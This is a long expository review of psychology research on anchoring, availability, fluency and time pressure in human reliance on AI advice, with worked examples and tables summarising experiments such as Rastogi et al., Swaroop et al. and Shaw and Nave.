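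Whether extra time helps depends on which explanation is right. Suppose an AI puts a roof repair at $9,000, and the bills a homeowner has seen suggest $7,000. If the homeowner adjusts step by step from $9,000, each extra minute should bring the estimate closer to $7,000. But if the AI's figure has made them think of rotten beams and storm damage, they may use the extra minute to think of more reasons why roofs are expensive. It would then be better to look for reasons the figure might be too high, a technique known as "consider the opposite".

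Later research has not fully supported either explanation. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, found that the source of the anchor matters less than whether people know which way to adjust. When people know the direction, paying them for accuracy makes them adjust further, even from a number someone else provided. People who are unsure of the direction may consider higher and lower values in turn and end up near where they began. A general warning that AI makes mistakes may therefore be of limited use, because it doesn't tell people whether a particular estimate is too high or too low.

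Selective accessibility has fared worse. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) consider it refuted in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, citing work by Harris and colleagues and by Bahník. But Epley and Gilovich's findings about what affects adjustment are also in doubt. In the 2024 replications, Röseler and colleagues found no evidence that anchoring depended on need for cognition, on doing another mental task at the same time, or on a warning about anchoring, whether people came up with their own anchors or the experimenters supplied them. FORRT's public record of replications lists a separate failure to reproduce the effect of warnings in its entry on *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*.

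People may also stop adjusting early because a large adjustment feels extreme. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* reports that, in seven studies with 5,279 people, participants were less likely to adjust by at least 6 units when the maximum adjustment was 6 than when it was 15. If this holds for AI estimates, a correction slider with a short range would discourage people from making large corrections, however much time they have.

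### Stopping early as a sensible trade

Adjusting takes time, so stopping early can be a good decision even if it leaves some error. Lieder and colleagues (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. A person starts at the anchor and repeatedly considers a small change. They always make a change that leads to a more plausible value, and occasionally make one that leads to a less plausible value. The best number of adjustments is

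t* = the value of t that minimises E[cost(x, x̂ₜ) + γt]

where x is the true value, x̂ₜ is the estimate after t adjustments, the cost is the size of the error, γ is the cost of the time each adjustment takes, and E means the average over what might happen. The influence of the anchor, a, shrinks by a roughly constant proportion with each adjustment:

average estimate after t adjustments ≈ a·rᵗ + x·(1 − rᵗ)

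where r is the share of the gap that remains after each adjustment. The first few adjustments therefore achieve the most, although later ones take just as long.

Suppose an AI estimates that a jar holds 60 coins. It really holds 40, and the person would arrive at 40 by making full use of what they know. Each adjustment closes a fifth of the remaining gap (so r is 0.8), and each coin of error costs a point. If an adjustment also costs a point, the first seven are worth making, and the person answers about 44. If hurry doubles the cost of time, only the first four are worth making, and the answer is about 48. Both answers are too high, but adjusting until the anchor no longer mattered would cost more in time than it saved in error. (The example ignores the random error that would remain in any case.)

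More adjustments move people closer to their own beliefs, which may be wrong. If the jar really held 60 coins, every adjustment toward 40 would make the answer worse, and the hurried person would do better. Lieder and colleagues also assume that people choose a number of adjustments that works well on average, not one that suits each question. Someone who has learned that an AI's estimates are usually close might therefore adjust very little, and be badly wrong when an estimate is far off.

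Lieder and colleagues tested the model in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (2018). People predicted when a commuter would get on a bus, using the timetable and examples of earlier delays. In some rounds they lost points for every second they took, for errors, or for both. In one experiment they had to come up with their own starting point, and in another they first said whether the commuter would leave before or after a given time. The table gives the estimated adjustment as a share of the distance from the starting point to the correct answer.

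| What cost points | Own starting point (24 people) | Time given in a question (43 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Errors | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Time | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Errors and time | 42.5% | 32.0% |

As the model predicts, people adjusted less when the charge for time was higher and more when the penalty for errors was higher, even if someone else supplied the anchor. But people could still take as long as they liked, so the charge per second was not a deadline. The percentages are also hard to interpret. The actual departure times were partly random, so even a perfect forecaster would have appeared to adjust too little.

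The analysis's estimates of people's starting points may also be wrong. The high and low times in the question belonged to two different buses, which ran twenty minutes apart in one of the stories. Yet the estimates were 9.7 and 12.7 minutes, only three minutes apart. This suggests that people mostly started from something other than the time in the question. Röseler and colleagues doubt that the effects in these experiments are anchoring at all.

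### Anchoring under a deadline

Before Röseler and colleagues' 2025 paper, few studies had tested how time limits affect anchoring, and their results were mixed. The paper reports four new experiments with 898 people. The team registered its predictions and methods in advance, which makes it harder to report only the results that suit a theory.

| Task | People | Time limits compared | Did people anchor? | Was anchoring stronger with less time? |
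|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the lengths of rivers | 180 | About two minutes for the whole list, or no limit | Yes, strongly | No |
| Mark distances between cities on a line | 290 | 4, 10, 16 or 22 seconds each | No, estimates moved away from the anchor | No |
| Choose between two counts of a letter | 60 | One second each, or no limit | No | No |
| Answer standard anchoring questions | 368 | Seven seconds each, or no limit | Yes, strongly | No |

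The first and last experiments are the most informative because only they found an effect that a deadline could strengthen. In the river experiment, estimates averaged 1,629 km longer with high anchors than with low ones under the time limit, and 1,507 km longer without it. This small difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance, and the experiment was too small to reliably detect anything but a fairly large effect.

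The last experiment is closer to reading an AI's answer, because the anchor appeared as another participant's answer and stayed on the screen for five seconds. People took 4.2 seconds on average with the time limit and 9.9 without it, but the limit did not make them anchor more. The researchers excluded 52 people who failed to answer in time. If those people were slow because they were still adjusting, excluding them could have hidden some of the effect. People might also have adjusted faster under the limit instead of stopping sooner.

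In the letter-counting experiment, people saw a hint and then chose between the correct count and a wrong one closer to the hint. They didn't clearly favour the wrong count, though with 60 participants this is weak evidence. Still, many AI answers are choices or explanations, and it isn't clear that findings about numerical estimates apply to them.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, did find that real AI estimates had more influence on people's answers under time pressure. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In each session, they had limited time for half of the images. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own earlier one. Time pressure did not increase how often experts gave up a correct estimate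 for a wrong AI one, which happened about 7% of the time, but it made the resulting errors larger.

A person whose own hurried estimate is poor has good reason to rely more on an accurate AI, so this result doesn't show that the experts adjusted too little. The statistics may also overstate the AI's influence. An AI that is usually close to the truth would partly predict the second estimates even of experts who ignored it, because they were looking at the same tissue. And if hurry made the experts' first estimates less consistent, those estimates would predict the second ones less well, which would make the AI's estimates seem to matter more. Röseler and colleagues' river experiment used anchors half or double the true length, which people had much less reason to follow. The two sets of results are therefore compatible if hurry makes people rely more on useful advice without making them more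 susceptible to arbitrary numbers. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tested more directly whether extra time weakens the influence of an AI's prediction.

### Ideas that come to mind easily

Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1973 that people judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of examples. They read out lists of names in which one sex was slightly more numerous but the other had the more famous names. Of 99 people who compared the numbers of men and women, 80 wrongly thought there were more of the sex with the more famous names. Letters such as R and K are more common in third place in English words than in first, but most people thought the opposite, because words are easier to search for by their first letter.

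Earlier experiments on availability couldn't show whether people judged by how many examples came to mind or by how easily they came. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues separated the two in 1991 by asking people to recall either six occasions when they had behaved assertively, which is easy, or twelve, which is hard. People who recalled twelve had more evidence of their assertiveness but rated themselves as less assertive than those who recalled six.

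Later findings are mixed. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2018) pooled 263 studies of this kind and found a medium-sized effect on average. The feeling of ease accounted for about a third to a half of the effect. They also found signs that unpublished null results had inflated the estimate. Yeager and colleagues (2019) did not reproduce the original pattern in representative samples of American adults.

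An AI's answer could affect judgment by making other explanations harder to think of. Once a person has read that a car won't start because of a flat battery, that explanation comes to mind at once, and a blocked fuel line is less likely to. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found something similar in 1978, using diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start. When they removed several major causes from the diagram, people raised their estimates for "all other problems" much less than they should have, and so did experienced mechanics. A chatbot's list of four possible causes might make a missing fifth just as hard to notice.

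A deadline should make people rely more on what is on the screen, because they have less time to think of anything else, but researchers don't appear to have tested this prediction cleanly with AI answers. Research on ease of recall also suggests that slowing people down could backfire. Someone who is asked to list ten reasons why the AI might be wrong and struggles after three may conclude that it is probably right.

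### When a remembered mistake puts people off

Availability can also make people reject good advice. Tversky and Kahneman note that seeing an overturned car temporarily makes accidents seem more likely. Similarly, one memorable AI mistake may outweigh hundreds of forgotten correct answers.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) used the term "algorithm aversion" for people's reluctance to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In several of their experiments, people forecast how well business students would do, and could tie their pay to either a statistical model's forecasts or human ones. People who had first seen the model's forecasts and how far off they were chose the model less often than people who hadn't, even when they had also seen it do better than the human.

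People lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake, so memorable errors can't fully explain the loss of confidence. People may expect machines to be perfect, or believe that, unlike people, algorithms don't learn from their mistakes.

Later studies showed that the aversion is far from universal. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that ordinary people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Their participants usually hadn't seen the algorithm make a mistake, so this doesn't contradict the earlier finding. Dietvorst and colleagues (2018) found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts, even slightly. In both papers the advice was a numerical estimate or forecast. A chatbot's mistakes may be harder to spot, which would make them less likely to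 put people off.

A memorable error might lower someone's trust in an AI so much that they check its answers even when rushed, and a rushed check can lead people to reject correct answers. Or rushed people may have no time to think about past errors. Van Rossum's QR-code experiment fits this second possibility, since time pressure reduced people's aversion to the less accurate AI. But it is one small study, and it didn't test whether people remembered particular mistakes.

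### Smooth text and repeated claims

Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true slightly more often than chance, and the hard-to-read ones at about chance level. The colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true, so people seem to have mistaken ease of reading for a sign of truth.

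The effect of repetition is better established. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) had students rate the truth of plausible statements, some true and some false, on three occasions two weeks apart. Ratings rose for repeated statements but not for new ones. Many researchers have since replicated this result, and the usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process. Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that repetition affected belief even when people knew enough to reject the statement. A person who reads a claim in a search summary, then in a chatbot's reply, and then on a web page that a chatbot wrote may find it more convincing each time, although all three could come from the same error.

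In 2007, Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues tested whether people think more carefully when text is harder to read. They gave 40 Princeton students the Cognitive Reflection Test in either a clear font or a small, pale grey one. With the clear font, 90% of students got at least one of the three questions wrong, compared with 35% with the pale one. This suggested that just changing the font could make people think more carefully.

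Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) combined the original data with 16 attempts to repeat the experiment, covering more than 7,000 people in total. They found that hard-to-read fonts slowed people down slightly but did not change how many problems they solved. There is therefore no good reason to expect people to check an AI answer better when it is harder to read. The finding doesn't contradict Reber and Schwarz, because clear print could make a statement seem a little more true even if unclear print doesn't improve people's reasoning.

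### Length and confidence in AI answers

When people write about something they don't understand, it often shows in the text. A language model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong, so smooth writing is a weaker sign of accuracy. Readers have to judge by other signs, such as an explanation's length and how sure it sounds.

Steyvers and colleagues (2025) tested how the length and wording of a language model's explanations affect people's trust in its answers. People read the model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, along with its explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its normal explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's estimates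 became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People might overestimate newer models less because those models make fewer mistakes, but this improvement is no reason to expect readers to stop treating length as a sign of quality.

In an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024), 404 people answered medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its replies expressed doubt in the first person, with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers. The improvement seemed to come from accepting fewer wrong answers, although people still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. Expressed doubt helps only if it appears mainly when the AI is likely to be wrong. Otherwise, it could just as easily make people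 reject right answers.

Neither experiment was designed to test the effect of a deadline, which is hard to predict. A short phrase of doubt takes a second to read, so it might work well on people in a hurry if they see it before they copy the answer. Hurried readers might glance at a long explanation and be impressed, or they might not read it at all because the answer is in the first line.

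## Timed experiments in which the AI's answer is displayed

Most anchoring experiments use numbers that carry little information, so they can't show how a deadline affects people reading a prediction that is usually right. A few research teams have shown people an AI's answer and varied how long they had to decide. Two of these teams gave the extra time at different moments, so their results can both be true even though they seem to conflict. Rastogi and colleagues found that people with more time rejected more of an AI's wrong predictions. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people with more time followed the AI's suggestions more often.

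### A model of how much the prediction counts

Rastogi and colleagues asked people to predict whether a student would pass or fail a class. They modelled the decision with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief in the light of evidence, and put an exponent on each part:

P(pass | record, AI) / P(fail | record, AI) = [P(record | pass) / P(record | fail)]^α × [P(AI | pass) / P(AI | fail)]^β × [P(pass) / P(fail)]^γ

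The left side is the odds of a pass after the person has seen the student's record and the AI's prediction, and the person answers "pass" if those odds are above 1. The first bracket on the right measures how much better the record fits a pass than a fail. The second does the same for the AI's prediction, and the third gives what the person expected before seeing either.

If all three exponents are 1, the person follows Bayes' rule. A β above 1 represents anchoring, in which the person gives the AI's prediction too much weight. With a γ above 1, the person gives too much weight to what they already believed, as in confirmation bias. A β below −1 describes people who treat weak support for an answer as a reason to choose the other one.

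Suppose a student's record is three times as common among students who fail as among those who pass, the person has no prior expectation, and the AI wrongly predicts a pass. If the person thinks the AI is right 70% of the time, its prediction multiplies the odds of a pass by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. The odds are then 2.33/3, or 0.78, so an unbiased person predicts a fail. If β is 1.5, the AI's prediction instead multiplies the odds by 2.33^1.5, or 3.56, which raises them to 1.19, and the person repeats the AI's mistake.

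The model treats the record and the prediction as separate pieces of evidence, which is questionable because the AI based its prediction on the same record. Someone who could interpret the record as well as the AI does would learn nothing from the prediction.

### Catching false predictions in 10 to 25 seconds

For their first experiment, Rastogi and colleagues recruited 47 people through an online crowdwork site. Participants judged students from ten facts about each one, such as absences, past failures and weekly hours of study. They practised on 15 students, learning the correct answer each time, and then judged 36 more with the AI's prediction on the screen. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, in blocks of nine, and couldn't move on before the time was up.

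The researchers wanted to include AI mistakes that people had a fair chance of recognising. They chose eight students whose results were moderately hard to predict but which the AI had predicted correctly, and showed participants the opposite prediction. People disagreed with these false predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The estimated increase was about one percentage point per extra second (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.8).

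This evidence is thin because each person saw only two false predictions at each time limit. Each percentage therefore comes from 94 answers, and the rise amounts to about 18 answers. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment directly with a larger sample.

On the other 28 students, people disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time, however long they had, so extra time didn't lead them to reject many more right answers. But the AI's own predictions were wrong for seven of these students. Even if every disagreement was justified, people caught fewer than half of those errors, and more time made no visible difference. People probably missed these errors because the AI tended to make them when a student's record was itself misleading, whereas the researchers' false predictions contradicted records people had learned to read.

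Participants also had a false idea of the AI's accuracy. To encourage anchoring, the researchers told them it was 85% and chose the students in the practice trials to match that figure, but only 58.3% of the AI's predictions in the main task were correct. In the example above, a person who believes the 85% figure multiplies the odds of a pass by 5.67, gets odds of 1.89 and predicts a pass, copying the AI's mistake without any bias. If they knew the true figure, they would multiply the odds by only 1.4 and predict a fail. Some of the agreement in this experiment may therefore reflect sensible use of bad information.

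Rastogi and colleagues treat agreement with the AI as a measure of anchoring, but they had no group that did the task without AI, so extra time may only have helped people read the records. Suppose that after 10 seconds a record looks three times as likely for a failing student as for a passing one, and after 25 seconds it looks eight times as likely. The odds of a pass then drop from 1.89 to 0.71, and the person rejects the AI's prediction of a pass while giving it the same weight as before. Under either explanation, people with more time caught more of the planted errors. But if the benefit came from reading the record, a pause would do little for someone who has only the AI's answer.

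### Time to look and time to reconsider

In Cao and colleagues' experiments, people gave a first response on their own, saw the AI's suggestion, and then gave a final answer. The tasks involved either spatial reasoning or estimating the number of objects. The researchers separately limited the time people had to work on the problem before their first response and the time they had to weigh the AI's suggestion afterwards.

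People were more likely to follow the AI's suggestion when they had longer to weigh it. The effect of having longer before giving a first answer depended on the task. People tended to keep their first answers.

Later accounts of this result can seem contradictory. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) write in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* both that time pressure could raise or lower reliance and that less time for the final decision usually lowered it. These statements are consistent if the mixed results come from the first period. For the second period, Cao and colleagues clearly report that people used the AI's suggestion less when they had less time to consider it.

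Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, offer a way to reconcile this with Rastogi and colleagues' result. People who are short of time may stay close to whichever answer came first, which was the AI's prediction in the student experiment and the person's own answer in Cao and colleagues' experiments.

A simpler explanation, which doesn't require anchoring, is that changing an answer takes time. A person has to read the suggestion, compare it with their own reasoning and decide which is better, and if time runs out, the first answer stays. Also, Rastogi and colleagues' participants could spend the extra seconds on the student's record, while Cao and colleagues' participants, who had already worked on the problem, could spend them on the advice.

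Following advice more often improves accuracy only if the advice tends to be right when it conflicts with the person's own answer. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 20 two-option questions and the AI is right on 14 of them. A person who switches to the AI's answer every time gains 14 correct answers and loses 6. If the AI is right on only 6, switching every time leaves the person with 8 fewer correct answers.

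### The AI's answer first or second

Swaroop and colleagues varied the time pressure and the order. Participants prescribed medicines for imaginary sick aliens, using a list of symptoms and rules that linked symptoms to medicines. The best medicine earned one point, an acceptable but inferior one earned half a point, and a wrong one earned nothing. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%, so copying it would score 0.70 points on average.

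One group saw the AI's recommendation and a short explanation along with the puzzle. A second group saw them only after giving their own answer. A third had no AI, and a fourth got a random mix of the three arrangements. People under time pressure had one clock counting down the whole session and another counting down a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle, plus 20 seconds to reconsider if the AI's recommendation came after their own answer. They could go over the 60 seconds, but the digits then turned red and ran into negative numbers.

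In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, with the clocks on in every other shift. Among people who saw the AI's answer first, overreliance was 51% without the clocks and 56% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But people who had worked against the clocks kept working at much the same pace after the clocks disappeared, which means many of the untimed shifts were hurried too.

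The second experiment avoided this problem. It gave 316 people a single 20-minute session, either with the clocks or without them.

| | Score per puzzle, no clocks | Score, clocks | Seconds per puzzle, no clocks | Seconds, clocks | Overreliance, no clocks | Overreliance, clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| AI first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
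| AI second | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |
| Random mix | 0.73 | 0.73 | 76 | 54 | 50% | 44% |

Time pressure raised overreliance by 18 percentage points when participants saw the AI's answer first, an increase that is unlikely to be due to chance. The increase was smaller and much less certain when they saw the AI's answer second.

Under time pressure, people who answered before seeing the AI did not copy fewer of its mistakes, which is evidence against the idea that hurried people simply stay with whatever came first. But the experiment is not a clean test of this idea, because people also gave their first answers under time pressure. Swaroop and colleagues count any match with an inferior or wrong recommendation as overreliance, so the figure includes people who rushed to the same inferior medicine on their own.

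Despite the extra overreliance, time pressure lowered the average score by only 0.03 when people saw the AI's answer first, and that drop may be noise. The AI's advice was less than the best on 40% of puzzles, so the 18-point rise in overreliance affected about 7 puzzles in 100, and on roughly half of those the copied answer still earned half a point. Without AI, the average score fell from 0.66 to 0.51 under time pressure. Seeing the AI's answer first therefore added 0.11 to the average score without time pressure and 0.23 with it. Relying more on a fairly good source is reasonable when people's own work gets this much worse.

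Hurried people also worked much faster when the AI's answer came first. At the average speeds in the table, they would finish about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and earn about 22 points. With the AI's answer second, they would finish about 22 puzzles and earn 17 points. Without the clocks, both groups would earn about 12 points. Showing the AI's answer second made hurried people copy fewer errors, but the score per puzzle barely differed between the two orders, so the main effect was to slow them down.

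Trained people can also benefit from displayed advice when time is short. Mastrianni and colleagues gave 35 surgeons, physicians and other medical providers limited time to decide on treatment in 12 simulated injury cases. They were more likely to be right with an AI's summary and recommendation than with no AI, even though some recommendations were wrong. All the cases were timed, so the experiment can't show whether they would have used the advice differently without a time limit.

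### People who copy and people who don't

Participants varied widely around these averages. Swaroop and colleagues split them into two equal groups by how often they accepted the AI's inferior and wrong answers. People who often accepted such answers in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too.

The group that overrelied less scored higher than both the AI alone and people working without it, but the group that overrelied more did not. This comparison is partly circular, because people were placed in the second group for accepting wrong answers, which also lowers their scores. The researchers therefore sorted people by how much they overrelied in the first half of the session and compared their scores in the second half. The pattern held, though one result was only marginal.

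The best order for people under time pressure seemed to depend on how much they overrelied on the AI and how hard the puzzle was. Among people in the random mix who overrelied more, the average score on hard puzzles was 55% when the AI's answer came first and 70% when it came second, but they were slower when it came second. People who overrelied less scored about the same on hard puzzles either way and were faster with the AI's answer first. These comparisons divide one part of the sample several times, and the researchers call them exploratory. They suggest that making everyone answer first would slow down some people who would gain little from it.

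Predicting who belongs to which group is hard. Need for cognition, the main personality traits and people's own reports of how they cope with time pressure were at most weakly linked to overreliance. Swaroop and colleagues measured each trait with only a few questions, which would make a real link harder to detect. They also thought the game-like task might have engaged people who don't usually enjoy effortful thinking.

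Without time pressure, people in the random mix copied more of the AI's mistakes on puzzles where they saw its answer first than did people who saw it first on every puzzle. Earlier research similarly found that people rely more on advice they get only some of the time. The difference disappeared under time pressure, possibly because hurry had already increased overreliance about as much as seeing the AI's answer less often would have.

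### What people make of the adviser

The QR-code experiment in van Rossum's master's thesis also compared AI and human advisers. People tended to go against the less accurate AI's advice, but less so when hurried. In Rastogi and colleagues' model, this tendency corresponds to a negative β.

Tending to choose against that AI's answer was a mistake on average, because an adviser that is right 60% of the time on a choice between two options still gives a small reason to favour its answer. Time pressure may therefore have helped people by keeping them from overthinking the AI's record.

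When the adviser was a human expert, time pressure increased agreement only if the advice was right 80% of the time. It did not increase agreement with a good AI. Each participant had only one kind of adviser, so this difference comes from comparing two fairly small groups and needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

A queue can also create time pressure. In *Algorithm Reliance, Fast and Slow*, Snyder, Keppler and Leider had people recommend jokes to simulated customers who arrived at random during five-minute rounds. People were more willing to use an algorithm's advice when the workload was heavy and when the algorithm was better. Compared with people who had no algorithm, those with the better one made better recommendations and those with the worse one did slightly worse.

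When customers are waiting in a queue, accepting an AI's advice quickly leaves more time for the next customer. But workers may not accept it quickly at first. In the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*, Snyder says that workers need time to learn that an algorithm performs well before an employer can expect it to make them faster.

### Deadlines, money and hard questions

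If people skip checks because checking isn't worth the time, higher stakes should make them check more. Two experiments suggest that higher stakes do make people put in more effort, but that the extra effort helps them little.

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's verdict and then gave a final answer. Each judged 24 reviews, eight under each of three payment rules. In the first, a correct answer earned a 50-cent bonus. In the second, a wrong answer also cost 80 cents. In the third, a correct answer earned the bonus only if it came within 30 seconds. Some people saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw highlighted words or a reason written by ChatGPT.

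When people could lose money, they took 40% longer to make their first decision and 10% longer to consider the AI's advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy fell slightly under the 30-second limit. Haduong and Smith conclude that the limit made people rely more heavily on the AI, and one participant described doing so.

Heavier reliance on the AI doesn't explain the measurements very well. In the groups that saw explanations, hurried people were less likely to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong, as we would expect if they relied on it more. But they were also less likely to correct a wrong answer when the AI was right, and heavier reliance should have made them more likely to. In the statistical analysis, the type of pressure reliably predicted accuracy but neither of these two measures. Hasty or careless answers seem at least as likely a cause of the results as greater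 trust in the AI.

Careful thought could also do little to improve accuracy. The researchers deliberately chose reviews on which the AI was right exactly half the time, so copying it was no better than tossing a coin. People working alone are right about 55% of the time on reviews like these, and someone who can't tell a fake review from a real one after 20 seconds probably can't after a minute. Rastogi and colleagues' participants, by contrast, had practised with feedback and could recognise many of the planted errors, so extra seconds were useful to them.

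Johnson (2026) set no time limit in *Raising the Stakes*. The 52 participants diagnosed a bone disease in pictures of imaginary creatures, first without AI and later with an AI that was right on 28 of 40 pictures. The disease was mild for one group, who could earn a £1.50 bonus for reaching 75% accuracy, and life-threatening for the other, who could earn £4.50 for reaching 90%. People who fell slightly short could still earn part of the bonus.

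The high-stakes group took longer when they had the AI's help, but they were no more accurate and accepted more of its wrong diagnoses. In the low-stakes group, people who spent longer on a picture were more likely to keep their earlier answer, whether it was right or wrong. Taking one standard deviation longer roughly tripled the odds that they would keep a right answer against wrong advice.

The estimates imply that taking longer helped people in the low-stakes group keep their right answers when the advice was wrong, but made almost no difference in the high-stakes group. The effect of time was 3.09 in the low-stakes group and 0.32 times that in the high-stakes group, which is almost exactly 1, meaning no effect. Johnson describes the high-stakes group as deferring more to wrong advice the longer they took, which is a stronger claim than these estimates support.

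Even that is uncertain, because people chose how long to take and probably spent longer on pictures that confused them. The two groups also rated the task as equally important, so it isn't clear that the life-threatening disease and larger bonus made the stakes feel higher. Johnson suggests that people who found the pictures hard to judge may have deferred to the AI to avoid responsibility for a mistake. If so, raising the stakes could make the AI's answer more appealing as well as make people spend longer on it.

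### What happens when time runs out

The experiments also differ in what people gained by answering quickly. Rastogi and colleagues' participants had to wait until the time was up, so copying the AI saved effort but no time. Swaroop and colleagues asked people to treat as many patients as they could and paid a $3 bonus to the best performer in each group. People could use time saved on one patient to treat the next, so they had a reason to accept the AI's answers quickly even without a time limit for each patient.

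A visible timer can speed people up more than the limit requires. Haduong and Smith's participants averaged about 30 seconds per review without the timer, the same as the limit, but 20 seconds with it. Swaroop and colleagues' hurried participants averaged 41 seconds when they saw the AI's answer first, although the recommended time was 60. In both studies, people had time left that they could have used for checking, so anxiety or habit may explain some of the deadline's effect.

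Timed experiments need a rule for scoring late answers, and the choice of rule can change the result. Haduong and Smith accepted late answers but withheld the bonus, while Swaroop and colleagues accepted them without a penalty. Shaw and Nave, whose participants could consult a chatbot, marked unfinished puzzles wrong.

Suppose an AI gives 30 wrong answers under a strict deadline, and a person accepts 15, rejects 12 and runs out of time on 3. If the researchers leave out the unfinished items, overreliance is 15 out of 27, or 56%. If they count them as rejections, because the person never agreed with the AI, it is 50%. If they count every failure to give the right answer as overreliance, it is 60%. The same behavior can therefore produce figures up to ten percentage points apart, which is more than half the rise in overreliance that Swaroop and colleagues found when the AI's answer came first.

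## Experiments with a chatbot that people may consult

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments to test a theory of how people think with AI. They let participants choose whether to ask a chatbot, and recorded how often participants asked and what they did with the reply.

### Adding a third system

Dual-process theories describe reasoning inside one person's head. Shaw and Nave's Tri-System Theory adds System 3, reasoning that an AI does outside the head and that people can consult. An AI's answer can start a person's thinking, inform it, or replace it.

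The theory distinguishes two ways of handing work to an AI. In cognitive offloading, a person delegates part of a task but stays in charge of the reasoning, like someone who uses a calculator for one sum in a tax return. In cognitive surrender, the person stops reasoning and adopts the AI's answer as their own. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be sensible when the AI is better at the task.

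Parts of this idea predate Shaw and Nave's work. Researchers have studied "automation bias", the habit of following automated aids even when they are wrong, since the 1990s. Chiriatti and colleagues had also proposed a "System 0", an AI layer that shapes information before people think about it. Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean something broader than automation bias, a general readiness to let the AI do the judging. The idea has spread quickly. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of students' maths work, attributes a fall in study time and retained knowledge to large-scale cognitive surrender.

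The theory mainly predicts that people with a chatbot will do better when it is right and worse when it is wrong. Almost any theory in which people sometimes take advice predicts the same. People would also show this pattern if they thought checking wasn't worth the effort, or if they followed the rule that chatbots are usually right. To identify surrender in particular, researchers need to know how closely people examined the chatbot's answer. Shaw and Nave recorded whether people opened the chat and what answers they gave, which is only indirect evidence of how closely they examined it.

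### Seven puzzles and an unreliable chatbot

Each experiment used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, reworded so that people were less likely to recognise them. The chatbot was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. When someone asked about the current puzzle, it gave either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, chosen at random. It otherwise behaved normally.

The first experiment took place in a university laboratory with no time limit. Of the 359 participants, 121 worked alone and 238 had the chatbot. The chatbot group opened the chat on a little over half of the puzzles. When they asked it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones, including the puzzles on which they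 never asked it.

The chatbot also made people more confident. Those who had it rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those who worked alone. Their average score was about 5 points higher, which justified only part of the roughly 12-point rise in confidence. Confidence also wasn't reliably lower among people who had faced more wrong answers from the chatbot. They had no feedback, so they could discover its mistakes only by solving the puzzles themselves.

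### How much the wrong answers cost

People followed four in five of the chatbot's wrong answers, but many would have given the same wrong answer anyway. Comparing them with people who worked alone makes it possible to estimate how many more right answers they would have given without the chatbot.

The chatbot's wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points over all puzzles, and people asked it about 52.8% of them. If it affected people only on the puzzles they asked about, it lowered accuracy on those by 14.3 / 0.528, or about 27 points. So for every 100 wrong answers people got, they followed about 80 but lost only about 27 right answers on balance. In most of the other 53 cases, they would probably have been wrong without the chatbot.

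The same reasoning lowers the estimate of how much the chatbot helped when it was right. Accuracy rose by 25.2 points over all puzzles, or about 46 more right answers per 100 consultations. People followed the chatbot in 93 of those 100, so about half of the time they would have answered correctly without it.

These estimates would be inaccurate if having a chat window made people try less hard on puzzles where they left it closed. In the second experiment, people who seldom or never opened the chat did about as well as people without one, which suggests that any such effect was small. However, the first group chose not to use the chat, so they may have been unusual in other ways.

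Another useful figure is how accurate the chatbot must be before access to it helps. If it is right on a share p of the puzzles, the expected score with access is 71.0p + 31.5(1 − p). That equals the unaided score of 45.8 when

p = (45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5) = 14.3 / 39.5 ≈ 36%

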